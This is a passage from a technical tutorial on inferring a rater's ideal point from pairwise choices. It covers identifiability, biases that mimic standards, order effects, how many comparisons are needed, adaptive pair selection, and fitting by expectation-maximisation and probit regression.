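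The problem remains if the ideal varies between choices, because with options on a sphere the choice probabilities depend only on μ/σ. It also remains if the rater is perfectly consistent, because every boundary between two points on a sphere passes through the centre, so all ideals along one ray from the centre lead to the same choices. Massimino and Davenport describe a milder version, with options drawn at random around the origin. They observe that if the options are bunched too tightly, nearly all the boundaries pass close to the origin, and even the ideal's distance from it becomes impossible to estimate accurately.

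Adding one option off the sphere fixes this if the others already determine kw. In the example, compare the answer at (0.6, 0.8) with an answer at the origin. The first rater picks the answer on the circle 88 per cent of the time, and the second picks it 97 per cent of the time. But if the software rescales every text, all texts lie on the sphere, so the analyst has to keep the original lengths, if they are meaningful, or add a feature that the rescaling does not change.

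### An unknown link

The calculations above rely on the exact shape of the link function, which nobody knows for a real rater. Suppose the observer knows only that the link F rises and is symmetric, so that F(x) + F(−x) = 1 and therefore F(0) = 1/2. On one dimension, the rater then splits evenly between two different answers exactly when their midpoint is the ideal. If a majority of choices favor the upper answer at midpoint 5.8 and the lower answer at midpoint 6.2, the ideal lies between 5.8 and 6.2 for any such link. With d features, each evenly split pair places w on one hyperplane, and d independent hyperplanes meet in a single point.

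This method also works under several other departures from the model. Random lapses do not move the even split. The noise constant can differ between pairs in an unknown way. If the ideal point varies between choices, the even split is at the median of its distribution, which equals μ when the distribution is symmetric.

Symmetry also lets the observer compare pairs on either side of the ideal. Suppose two pairs have the same gap but midpoints of 4 and 9. The rater picks the upper answer 80 per cent of the time in the first pair and the lower answer 90 per cent of the time in the second. The rater is surer about the second pair, so the ideal must be farther from 9 than from 4, which places it between 4 and 6.5. If the two percentages had been equal, the ideal would be exactly 6.5.

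Pairs whose midpoints are all far from the ideal do little to locate it unless the link is known. Suppose a rater has a wandering ideal with μ = 6 and σ = 2, and compares the pairs (2, 0) and (3, 1), whose midpoints are 1 and 2. The rater picks the upper answer 99.38 and 97.72 per cent of the time. To estimate the ideal, an analyst must extrapolate to the midpoint at which the rater would pick each answer half the time. Assuming a normal link gives the correct value of 6, while a logistic link fits the same two rates perfectly but gives about 4.9. The estimate depends on the assumed link because the data include no pairs with midpoints near the ideal.

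*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data cannot identify the difference in merit between two players. In its model of contests, the winner depends on that difference, an observed advantage, and noise from an unknown distribution. Suppose the noise lies between −1 and 1, the merit difference lies between 0 and 1, and the advantage is always either above 2 or below −2. The advantage then decides every contest, so even unlimited results cannot narrow down the merit difference any further. If the advantage can instead take any value from −5 to 5, some contests are close and the merit difference becomes identifiable. On the caution scale, the midpoint between two options takes the place of the advantage, so an observer has to choose pairs whose midpoints cover the region where the rater hesitates.

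### A bias that looks like a standard

All of these methods recover the point that describes the rater's choices, which may not be the rater's standard. Suppose a rater believes that caution 6 serves patients best. Warnings also make an answer look professional, and this impression adds c to the answer's appeal for each unit of caution, even though the rater would disown it on reflection. With several features the bias adds c·x, where c is a vector. The total utility is −‖x − w‖² + c·x, and completing the square gives

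−‖x − w‖² + c·x = −‖x − (w + c/2)‖² + ‖w + c/2‖² − ‖w‖².

The last two terms don't depend on x, so they cancel when the rater compares two answers. A rater with ideal w and bias c therefore chooses exactly like an unbiased rater with ideal w + c/2.

With w = 6 and c = 2, the apparent ideal is 7. Suppose the rater compares answers at 8 and 5. By their own standard, the rater would favour 5, which is one step from 6, over 8, which is two steps away. But the bias adds 16 to the utility of the answer at 8 and 10 to that of the answer at 5, giving totals of 12 and 9, so the rater tends to pick 8. For an unbiased rater whose true ideal is 7, the utilities are −1 and −4. The difference is 3 for both raters. Their utility differences also match on every other pair, so the two raters have the same choice probabilities under any shared link and noise constant.

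More data or better-chosen pairs can't resolve this ambiguity. Even if the rank condition holds, more choices only make the observer more certain that the apparent ideal is 7. If the observer initially thinks the rater is three times as likely to be unbiased with ideal 7 as biased with ideal 6, the odds are still three to one after a million choices. These odds matter to someone who has to write the answers and must decide whether to aim for 6 or 7. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on this kind of ambiguity, observes that the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions has no practical importance, but that is true only for someone who just wants to predict the rater.

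A bias of some other shape might be detectable, because the utility would no longer be a quadratic with equal weights on all features. But detecting that difference would not establish that it is a bias. A rater might mind reckless answers more than timid ones because of a bias, or because that is the rater's considered standard.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same equivalence for a simulated user who learns by trying several options but misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. This user's sequence of actions has exactly the same distribution as that of an unbiased user whose options have different success rates, so no method that sees only actions can tell the two apart better than chance. An observer can sometimes tell them apart by forcing an option to fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will abandon the option, while a user with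 confirmation bias, who discounts failures of a favoured option, will keep choosing it. This works because confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. Forced failures are uninformative when the user has a fixed bias and always recognises a failure as a failure.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a theorem about the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which records how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, error and bias. The observer knows exactly how the person acts in every situation and wants to infer the reward function.

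Every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Observing behaviour therefore cannot, on its own, rule out any reward function. This is similar to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together, and they show that some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that the person values each action for its own sake and always takes the one they value. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's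 length. For the rater, the reversed explanation is that caution 6 is the worst possible level and the rater always tries to pick the worse answer. This explanation fits the choices exactly as well as the sensible one and is about as simple.

Their further claim, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, is weaker. They call it a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence, such as the amount of detail needed to describe how strongly a bias affects the value one person places on chocolate and on wine. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. But the sign reversal requires little more than a language that can express a minus sign briefly, and it is enough to show that favoring simple explanations is not a general remedy.

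The rater's linear bias creates a much smaller ambiguity, since it moves the ideal from 6 to 7 instead of turning it into the worst point. In one respect this ambiguity is harder to resolve, because a rater who slightly overvalues warnings is far more believable than one who always seeks the worse answer. Simplicity favours the account without c, which has one fewer parameter and puts the ideal at 7, but that account is wrong whenever the rater is biased.

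### Outside information

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two such assumptions on simulated agents moving around a grid.

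Their first assumption, that the agent acts close to optimally, rules out a rater who seeks the worse answer. It doesn't help to choose between 6 and 7, because it favours whichever explanation has less bias. Their second assumption, that the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks and can learn the bias from those, does help. If the rater is told to pick whichever answer is closer to caution 4, and the choices split evenly at midpoint 5, then the bias has moved the apparent target by 1. So c is 2, and subtracting 1 from the apparent ideal of 7 gives 6.

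The correction is valid only if the rater has the same bias when following an instruction as when judging freely. Shah and colleagues consider their version of this assumption strong, since people may use different shortcuts in different tasks. In their experiments, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but they had to use a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, and the network's inaccuracies hurt performance more than learning the bias helped.

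An observer could instead assume a value for c from earlier research. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how wrong such an assumption about behaviour can be before conclusions about preferences become unsound. For a linear bias, an error in c shifts the inferred ideal by half that error.

Another possibility is to look at how the rater reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob and have judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. The two calculations use different information, so someone who could inspect them would know which goal she had. A rater's written reasons might serve the same purpose, if they accurately record the reasoning.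 Asking raters directly about their standards is less reliable than it sounds, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

Some extra questions resolve a different ambiguity without removing the bias. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer's value has its own mean and spread. Pairwise choices don't determine the means and spreads, but the probabilities that an answer's value exceeds each of two known thresholds do. The algebra is the same as for recovering μ and σ from two midpoints. If a rater who overvalues warnings also judges whether answers pass the thresholds, the warnings will inflate those judgements too.

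### A bias towards the option shown first

Raters may also favour whichever answer they see first, and an observer can detect this bias from choices alone. Suppose that being first adds δ to an answer's log-odds, and let D be the log-odds of choosing a over b without the bias. The log-odds of choosing a are then D + δ when a comes first and D − δ when it comes second. Half their sum is D, and half their difference is δ.

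For the answers at 7 and 4, with an ideal of 6 and k = 0.133, D is 0.4. If δ is 0.5, the rater picks the answer at 7 about 71 per cent of the time when it comes first and about 48 per cent when it comes second. From these two rates, the observer recovers D = 0.4, which gives the unbiased rate of 60 per cent.

Swapping works even when the link F is unknown, provided it is symmetric. In that case F(D + δ) + F(D − δ) equals 1 exactly when D is zero, so showing each pair equally often in both orders still gives an even split at the ideal. Without swapping, order bias can be mistaken for a different standard. A designer who always shows the more cautious answer first, in pairs three units apart, will find an apparent ideal of about 6.6 for this rater.

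The observer can separate the effect of order from that of caution because an answer at 7 stays equally cautious when it moves from first place to second. Its warnings also move with it, so rearranging the answers cannot separate the warnings' appeal from the rater's standard. Home advantage in sport is like order because it helps a team in some matches and hurts it in others, and Song and colleagues' model estimates it separately from merit.

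Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) used a related method to study perception in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*. They asked people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined reference on its right. Someone who presses "up" too often may see the pattern as tilted or may prefer that key. The choices depend only on the difference between these two biases, so they can't show how large each one is. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* describes the same problem in animal experiments. To separate the biases, Linares and colleagues also asked for judgements relative to a reference on the left, which swaps the keys for the two tilts. The swap reverses the effect of a key preference on the judged tilt but not the effect of a perceptual bias. Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15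 had a decision bias.

*The length of a piece of string* adapts the method to pairs by asking which of two lines is longer and, separately, which is shorter. An experimenter could also ask a rater which of two answers is worse. A rater who favours the first answer shown would tend to name it under both questions, which would reveal the habit. But the second question would not distinguish a rater who overvalues warnings from one with a higher ideal, because both would name the less cautious answer as worse wherever they had named the more cautious one as better. Linares and colleagues could call a perceived tilt a bias because they knew which patterns were horizontal, but an observer of caution ratings has no external measure of the right amount of caution.

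## How many comparisons are needed, and which pairs should be asked?

Even when the choice probabilities would uniquely determine a rater's ideal point, an analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. A set of 1,000 answers contains almost half a million pairs, and a rater may be willing to judge only a hundred. The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on how noisy the rater is and on whether the analyst can choose each pair after seeing the earlier choices.

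### Bisection with a consistent rater

If the rater follows the strict nearest-option rule, the quickest way to find their ideal on a single scale is to halve the interval that contains it with each choice. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the rater's ideal is 6. The analyst first shows answers at 4 and 6, whose midpoint is 5. The rater picks the answer at 6, so the ideal lies above 5. The next two pairs have midpoints at 7.5 and 6.25, and the rater picks the lower answer both times, so the ideal lies between 5 and 6.25. After ten choices, the interval is 10/2¹⁰, or about 0.01, wide.

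No other method can guarantee a narrower interval, because ten choices can produce only 1,024 sequences of outcomes and so can divide the scale into at most 1,024 pieces. An analyst who fixed all the pairs in advance would need 1,023 pairs with evenly spaced midpoints to get pieces that small.

Bisection depends on every choice being correct. If the rater's ideal varies with μ = 6 and σ = 2, the rater picks the lower answer from a pair with midpoint 5 about 31 per cent of the time. Bisection then discards everything above 5, and later choices cannot restore it.

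### The standard error with a wandering ideal

A noisy rater has to make many choices, and the analyst works from the proportions. Suppose σ is known to be 2 and the rater makes n independent choices between pairs with midpoint m. The share of upper answers estimates P = Φ(z), where z = (μ − m)/σ, with a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). To turn an error in P into an error in μ, divide by the slope of P with respect to μ, which is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of the normal curve:

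standard error of μ ≈ σ√(P(1 − P)/n) / φ(z).

The standard error of μ is smallest when the midpoint is at μ. P is one half there, so 100 choices give the share a standard error of 0.05. The slope is 0.399/2, or about 0.20 per unit of caution, so the standard error of μ is about 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. If the analyst could observe the wandering ideal directly, the average of 100 observations would have a standard error of σ/√n = 2/10 = 0.20. The standard error from choices is larger by a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25, so it takes about 157 choices at the best midpoint to match the precision of 100 direct observations.

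The best midpoint is the unknown μ, but a rough guess is good enough. Using a midpoint of 5 instead of 6 raises the standard error only to 0.26, and using 4 raises it to 0.30, but using 1 raises it to 0.90. Noise also changes how fast accuracy improves, because halving the standard error now takes four times as many choices. Reaching 0.01 would take about 63,000 choices, even at the best midpoint.

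A conflict arises when σ is unknown too, because the evenly split pairs that are most informative about μ say nothing about σ. If the analyst places half the choices at each of two midpoints equally far from μ, the standard error of σ is that of μ divided by |z|. For 100 choices in total, with μ = 6 and σ = 2, this gives:

| Midpoints | Standard error of μ | Standard error of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 0.25 | no estimate possible |
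| 5 and 7 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 and 9 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Midpoints at 4 and 8 are a reasonable compromise. An analyst who only wants to know which answer to write can use midpoints closer to 6, but predicting how often the rater will change their mind requires the outer pairs.

The best gap between the answers depends on the kind of noise. If the rater's ideal wanders from one choice to the next, the gap makes no difference. If the noise is in the comparison, the link is logistic and the midpoint is at the ideal, then n choices between answers at a and b estimate the ideal with a standard error of 1/(k|a − b|√n). For k = 0.133 and 100 choices, the standard error is 0.75 with answers at 6.5 and 5.5, and 0.09 with answers at 10 and 2. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of noise is present should therefore use wide pairs centred on the current estimate, unless the rater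 becomes less reliable as the answers move apart.

### Guarantees for random pairs and for pairs chosen in stages

With several features there is no single interval to halve, and Massimino and Davenport ask how well pairs drawn at random would do. They assume that the analyst knows the position of every option, that the ideal lies within a distance R of the origin in d dimensions, and that both options in a pair come from a normal distribution with variance 2R²/d on each feature. For a consistent rater, they prove that a number of choices proportional to

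(R/ε)(d log(R√d/ε) + log(1/η))

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − η, that any two ideals compatible with all the choices are within ε of each other. Apart from the logarithms, the number grows in proportion to dR/ε.

In the proof, if two candidate ideals are at least ε apart, the boundary of a random pair passes between them with probability at least a constant times ε/R, so on the order of R/ε random pairs will probably separate them. The factor d and the logarithms come from making this hold for all such candidates at once. For the lower bound, a fixed set of m boundaries divides the space into at most (em/d)^d cells. If m is below 2dR/(eε), at least one cell is large enough to contain two points ε apart.

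These results establish the rate but give little information about the actual number of choices needed. The constant in the proof of the upper bound is about 950. For two features, R = 5, ε = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires more than 100,000 choices, while the lower bound is 8.

If the analyst can choose pairs in stages, the required number of comparisons grows roughly as d log d × log(R/ε), with the logarithm replacing R/ε itself. After each stage, the analyst centres the distribution of options on the current estimate and halves its radius, a version of bisection for many dimensions. In simulations with three features, using more stages made the estimates worse when there were few choices, because a poor early estimate centred the later stages on the wrong region. With enough choices, the gain was as large as the theory predicts.

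The staged method requires options at arbitrary positions, which is realistic for mixing drinks but less so for recommending films. Massimino and Davenport also tried it with a fixed set of 10,000 simulated items, using the items nearest to the positions they wanted.

The paper's results on noise cover random pairs. If an adversary reverses a fraction κ of the choices, and can pick which ones, the error is at most about 950κR, plus a term that shrinks roughly as √(d/m) with the number of choices m. The ideal and its estimate both lie within R of the origin, so the error can never exceed 2R, and the bound is informative only if fewer than about 1 choice in 475 is reversed. The bound also requires the fitting procedure to end with a positive margin, which is not guaranteed. In simulations with five features and 1,000 pairs, however, the error grew rapidly only when the adversary reversed more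 than about 17 per cent of the choices, starting with those whose boundaries lay farthest from the ideal.

For a wandering ideal, the bound contains a term proportional to σ√d that doesn't shrink with more data. This floor comes from the method, which fits as many choices as possible without using the shape of the noise. The single-scale calculation has no such floor, and 10,000 choices would reduce its standard error from 0.25 to 0.025. In a third case, the rater makes every choice from a displaced ideal, like the rater who overvalues warnings, and the error from that displacement remains however many choices are collected.

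### Ranking a fixed stock

Often the analyst only needs to rank an existing set of answers. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), Jamieson and Nowak show that, under the ideal-point model, about d log n adaptively chosen comparisons are enough, on average, to rank n options in d dimensions. Their method goes through the pairs in random order and asks about a pair only if its boundary cuts the region of ideal points still possible. It skips the other pairs because the rater's earlier choices already determine which option the rater prefers.

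The ideal-point model reduces the number of comparisons needed because it allows fewer rankings. In one dimension, 100 answers have 4,950 pairwise midpoints. If these are distinct, there are 4,951 possible rankings, and bisecting the sorted midpoints finds the right one in at most 13 choices. Without the model, there are 100! possible rankings, and no method can distinguish them all in fewer than 525 choices.

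Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of this advantage. To be sure of the ranking, the analyst has to ask about the two pairs whose midpoints lie just below and just above the ideal. In a random order, the analyst reaches the second of these after about 3,300 of the 4,950 pairs on average. Jamieson and Nowak find that a random order requires almost all pairs in general. This is consistent with the previous section's bound for random pairs, because that bound covers only estimating the ideal to within ε. Two answers at nearly the same distance from the ideal can remain unranked even when the ideal is known quite accurately.

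The paper deals with noise by asking the same question several times and taking a majority vote. This works if the errors are independent, but it takes many more repetitions when the pair's midpoint is close to the rater's ideal. For example, if the midpoint is 5.9, a rater with μ = 6 and σ = 2 picks the upper answer 52 per cent of the time, so the majority needs about 1,700 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of being right. Repetition doesn't help if the rater makes the same mistake every time, a case that the paper treats separately.

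*Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity* (Ailon, 2011) assumes no features and allows inconsistent preferences. Its algorithm searches for a ranking of n items that disagrees with as few choices as possible. It needs at most n multiplied by a polynomial in log n and 1/ε choices, where ε limits how much worse the ranking may be than the best one. The number of choices needed grows at least in proportion to the number of items, whereas under the ideal-point model it grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

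### Choosing the next pair by expected information

Majority voting is meant to remove noise from the answers before they are used to locate the ideal point. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal and colleagues instead use a model of the noise both to choose the pairs and to estimate the ideal point.

The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the ideal point, uniform over a box. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies this distribution by the probability of that choice at every possible ideal, and the result is the posterior. The computer represents the posterior by a batch of sample points. For each candidate pair, it then calculates how much the rater's choice would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the ideal:

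information = H(choice) − average of H(choice given w).

Here H is entropy, which measures the unpredictability of a choice and reaches 1 bit for an even split. The analyst asks the rater to compare the most informative pair, updates the posterior and repeats. The final estimate is the posterior mean.

The second term is important because uncertainty about the ideal and noise in the rater's comparisons can both make a choice unpredictable. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be 5 or 7, and the rater has comparison noise with k = 0.133. The analyst expects an even split between answers at 10 and 2, and also between answers at 6.5 and 5.5. For the first pair, a rater with ideal 7 picks the higher answer 89 per cent of the time and a rater with ideal 5 picks it 11 per cent of the time, so the choice gives 0.51 bits of information about the ideal. For the second pair, the rates are 57 and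 43 per cent, and the choice gives 0.01 bits because most of its unpredictability comes from noise. A choice between answers at 5 and 1 gives 0.03 bits, because a rater with either ideal would probably pick 5.

Calculating the expected information from every pair is slow, so Canal and colleagues propose two simpler rules. Both give higher scores to pairs with a large k and with features on which the posterior is widely spread. The first, equiprobable-max-variance, subtracts a penalty when the predicted split is far from even. The second, mean-cut-max-variance, instead penalises the distance between the pair's boundary and the posterior mean, so it needs only the posterior's mean and covariance, not a separate prediction for every pair. With four features, 1,000 sample points and 50,000 candidate pairs, the full information calculation takes on the order of 200 million operations, while the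 mean-cut rule takes fewer than one million.

The paper also proves that if the ideal lies in a box with sides of length 1, any method's mean squared error after i choices is at least d × 2^(−2i/d)/(2πe). Even at the best rate this bound allows, halving the typical error takes d more choices. In the paper's upper bound for the equiprobable rule, noise adds a term proportional to 1/(εk²), ignoring logarithms, where ε limits the size of the posterior and is measured like a variance. Halving the standard error then takes about four times as many choices, as it did for 100 choices at one midpoint. The general lower bound has no such noise term, which the authors suspect is a weakness of their proof. The standard-error calculation supports their suspicion for a wandering ideal, because even the best midpoint provides only a fixed amount of information per choice. Choosing pairs adaptively can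 find the right region quickly, but averaging out the noise after that is still slow.

These bounds concern the volume of the posterior, and a long thin region can have a small volume while leaving the ideal uncertain in one direction. The evidence on the error itself comes from simulations. The researchers built a map of 10,000 foods from 958,479 human judgements of which foods were similar. They generated random ideal points on this map and simulated 80 choices for each, with 50 trials per method. In four dimensions, the two rules that need less computation performed about as well as the full information calculation. All three estimated the ideal much more accurately than random pairs, the staged method or majority voting, and also ranked random sets of 15 foods better.

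Random pairs came second, ahead of both older adaptive methods, when the analyst used the posterior mean as the estimate. So in this test, modelling the noise helped more than choosing pairs adaptively without modelling it. When the simulated users had normal instead of logistic noise, every method did worse but the ranking stayed the same. The foods and the similarity judgements were real, but the answers to the preference questions were all simulated, so the experiment can't show whether people's tastes follow distances on the map.

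### When the feature space is wrong

All these methods except Ailon's take the options' positions as given. Suppose the rater's ideal is caution 6 and length 4, but the analyst records only caution. Warnings add length, so in every pair the more cautious answer has length 6 and the other has length 4. If the caution scores differ by 2 and have midpoint m, the more cautious answer's advantage in squared distance is 4(6 − m) − 4, which is zero at m = 5. Bisection will therefore converge on 5 instead of 6, to within 0.01 after ten choices. With a noisy rater, more choices shrink the standard error around the same wrong value. Neither the width of the interval nor the standard error reveals this error, because both are calculated as if only caution mattered.

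Massimino and Davenport's guarantee still holds if a few choices contradict the map, because these can be treated as if an adversary had reversed them. With a real map, there may be far more such choices. When Jamieson and Nowak tested their method on human judgements, the map they had fitted to the data disagreed with 21 to 23 per cent of the labels. That is about a hundred times what the guarantee allows, and more than the level at which the simulated estimates got worse under adversarial errors.

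Another problem with adaptive ranking is that it never asks about pairs whose outcome the map seems to settle, so if the map is wrong about such a pair, the mistake stays in the ranking. The information-based method has a similar weakness because its posterior narrows as choices accumulate, even if no point on the map describes the rater. The test with normal noise doesn't address errors in the map, since it changed the shape of the noise but kept the positions correct.

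An analyst can set aside some randomly chosen pairs, use the fitted ideal to predict the rater's choices on them, and compare the share of wrong predictions with the error rate that the noise model implies. Too many wrong predictions suggest a missing feature or a poor map, though a wrong noise model could also produce them. In the example above, the random pairs would have to include some in which the more cautious answer is the shorter one. Correcting the map takes further comparisons to learn positions or feature weights, and the food study's count of the questions needed to find an ideal excludes its 958,479 similarity judgements.

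## How does expectation-maximisation fit an ideal point?

If a rater has compared pairs at only two midpoints, an analyst can solve two equations for μ and σ. With twenty midpoints, no μ and σ will satisfy all twenty equations, because each observed share differs a little from its true probability, so the analyst looks for the values with the highest likelihood. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977, is one way to find them.

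The wandering model would be easy to fit if the ideals were visible. The rater draws a fresh ideal for each choice, so the best estimates of μ and σ would be the average and standard deviation of those draws. The analyst sees only the choices, each of which shows on which side of the midpoint the draw fell. Expectation-maximisation (EM) begins with a guess at μ and σ. In the expectation step, or E-step, it calculates the mean and variance of each hidden ideal, given the choice and the current guess. In the maximisation step, or M-step, it re-estimates μ and σ from those results. It then repeats both steps with the new values.

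### The E-step and the M-step

Suppose the rater picked the upper answer from a pair with midpoint m. The ideal W came from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and the choice shows that W was above m. Given that choice, W follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the original curve above m, rescaled so that its area is 1.

Its mean and variance are easier to find in standard units. Let Z = (W − μ)/σ, so that the cut-off is α = (m − μ)/σ and the area above it is 1 − Φ(α). The slope of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral of xφ(x) from α upwards is φ(α). Dividing by the area gives the mean of Z:

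h = φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)).

Integrating x²φ(x) by parts gives αφ(α) + 1 − Φ(α), so the mean of Z² is 1 + αh and the variance of Z is 1 + αh − h². In the original units, the hidden ideal behind an upper choice has

mean e = μ + σh and variance v = σ²(1 + αh − h²).

For a lower choice, the remaining part of the curve is below m. With g = φ(α)/Φ(α), the same steps give

mean e = μ − σg and variance v = σ²(1 − αg − g²).

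For the M-step, write down the log-likelihood that the analyst would maximise if the n ideals were visible. Apart from a constant, it is

−n log σ − Σ(Wᵢ − μ)²/(2σ²).

The ideals are hidden, so EM replaces each squared term by its expected value, vᵢ + (eᵢ − μ)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives the new estimates:

new μ = average of eᵢ, and new σ² = average of vᵢ + (eᵢ − new μ)².

The variances vᵢ are needed because a hidden ideal doesn't sit exactly at its expected position. Leaving them out would make σ too small.

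### One iteration

A rater has made 100 choices at midpoint 5, picking the upper answer 69 times, and 100 at midpoint 8, picking it 16 times. The analyst starts from μ = 5 and σ = 2, so the cut-offs are α = 0 and α = 1.5. The E-step then gives the following.

| Midpoint | Choice | Number | Mean of hidden ideal | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | upper | 69 | 6.60 | 1.45 |
| 5 | lower | 31 | 3.40 | 1.45 |
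| 8 | upper | 16 | 8.88 | 0.60 |
| 8 | lower | 84 | 4.72 | 3.09 |

The starting values predict about 7 upper choices at midpoint 8, but the rater made 16. Each of those 16 choices implies a hidden ideal near 8.9, which raises the average. The 84 lower choices have little effect because an ideal drawn around 5 would usually be below 8.

The new mean is (69 × 6.60 + 31 × 3.40 + 16 × 8.88 + 84 × 4.72)/200, or about 5.50. The new σ² is the average of each variance plus the squared distance of each mean from 5.50, which comes to 4.33, so σ is about 2.08. Without the variances, σ would have come out at 1.50. Repeating the two steps gives:

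| Iteration | μ | σ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5.00 | 2.00 | −118.42 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 2.08 | −108.76 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 2.10 | −106.59 |
| 3 | 5.87 | 2.10 | −106.08 |
| 7 | 5.98 | 2.07 | −105.90 |
| maximum | 6.00 | 2.01 | −105.88 |

### Why the likelihood never falls

The log-likelihood rises in every row, and a short proof shows that an EM iteration can never lower it. Let θ stand for μ and σ together. By the definition of conditional probability, for any value of the hidden ideals W,

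log p(choices | θ) = log p(W, choices | θ) − log p(W | choices, θ).

The left side doesn't contain W, so it stays the same if we average both sides over the distribution of W that the E-step computed from the old θ. If we call the two averages on the right Q(θ) and R(θ), the log-likelihood is Q(θ) − R(θ).

The M-step chooses the new θ to maximise Q, so Q cannot fall. The change in R is the average logarithm of a ratio, the new density of W given the choices divided by the old one. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the logarithm of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality). The average is taken over the old density, and multiplying the ratio by the old density gives the new density, which integrates to 1. The average ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so R cannot rise. The log-likelihood therefore rises by at least as much as Q.

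The proof guarantees only that each step raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. It doesn't show how fast the likelihood will rise or whether it will reach its global maximum.

### Probit regression for the small case

For this rater, EM is unnecessary. The choice probability Φ((μ − m)/σ) equals Φ(β₀ + β₁m), with β₀ = μ/σ and β₁ = −1/σ. This is an ordinary probit regression of the choice on the midpoint, which standard software fits in a few steps. The fit gives β₀ = 2.98 and β₁ = −0.497, so σ = 1/0.497 = 2.01 and μ = 2.98/0.497 = 6.00. The log-likelihood is concave in β₀ and β₁, so it has no second peak.

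With several features, probit regression still works if the ideal varies equally on all of them. If it varies more on some features than on others, the denominator of the choice formula contains the unknown covariance matrix Σ and differs from pair to pair, so the model is no longer an ordinary probit. The E-step remains simple, because a single choice cuts the distribution of W along one direction only. Write d for a − b and s for √(dᵀΣd). After the rater chooses a, the mean of the hidden ideal is

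e = μ + (Σd/s)h, with the cut-off at α = d·(m − μ)/s.

If the two answers differ only in caution, the choice between them changes the expected ideal length only when the rater's ideals for caution and length are correlated, because otherwise Σd has no length component.

### A rater who keeps one ideal over many choices

All of this assumes that a rater draws a new ideal for every choice. Suppose instead that each of many raters draws one ideal from a normal distribution and keeps it throughout, so that μ and σ describe how ideals vary between raters. One rater's choices are then no longer independent. With μ = 6 and σ = 2, the probability that a rater chooses the upper option in a pair with midpoint 5 and the lower option in a pair with midpoint 8 is 0.53, the probability that the ideal lies between 5 and 8. If the rater drew a new ideal for each choice, it would be 0.69 × 0.84 = 0.58. The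 opposite pattern, lower at 5 and upper at 8, is impossible if the rater keeps one ideal, but has probability 0.05 with new draws.

Tsai and Böckenholt (2001), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor and ideal point models for paired comparison data*, complain that analysts routinely treat such choices as independent. They call this a serious misspecification that can lead to wrong conclusions about the statistics and the subject matter.

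In one dimension, the E-step is still easy when a rater keeps the same ideal across choices. The choices confine the ideal to an interval, and the mean of a normal distribution truncated to that interval has a simple formula. For the rater who chose upper at 5 and lower at 8, the ideal lies between 5 and 8, and its mean is 6.41. In several dimensions, the choices confine the ideal to a cell with many flat sides, and in general no formula gives the mean or covariance of a normal distribution truncated to such a cell.

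The model also needs some comparison error, because without it one contradictory choice would reduce the likelihood to zero. With error, the likelihood falls gradually across the cell's boundaries, but the averages still require an integral over all the features. A grid of 20 values per feature has 400 points for two features and 3.2 million for five, and the algorithm has to evaluate every point for each rater in every iteration.

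If the options' values can vary freely instead of following from a few known features, the integrals have even more dimensions. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes 303 Viennese students who compared six universities in all 15 pairs. One way of writing the likelihood requires 303 integrals of dimension 5, and another requires 303 of dimension 15.

### Monte Carlo EM

Monte Carlo EM replaces the averages the analyst can't calculate with averages over random draws. For each rater, the computer simulates many ideals consistent with the choices and the current parameters. The M-step then averages the simulated ideals as if they had been observed.

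Gibbs sampling is a common way to draw ideals for the E-step. Drawing them from the current normal distribution and discarding those that don't fit would waste most draws, because few random ideals would fit 15 choices. Gibbs sampling instead draws the hidden quantities in turn. For each choice, let the lead be the advantage of one answer over the other, including the comparison error. Given the rater's ideal, each lead has a normal distribution restricted to the side of zero that matches the choice, which is easy to draw from. Given all the leads, the new ideal is drawn from an ordinary normal distribution whose mean comes from a linear regression. After many rounds, the ideals approximately follow the distribution that the E-step requires.

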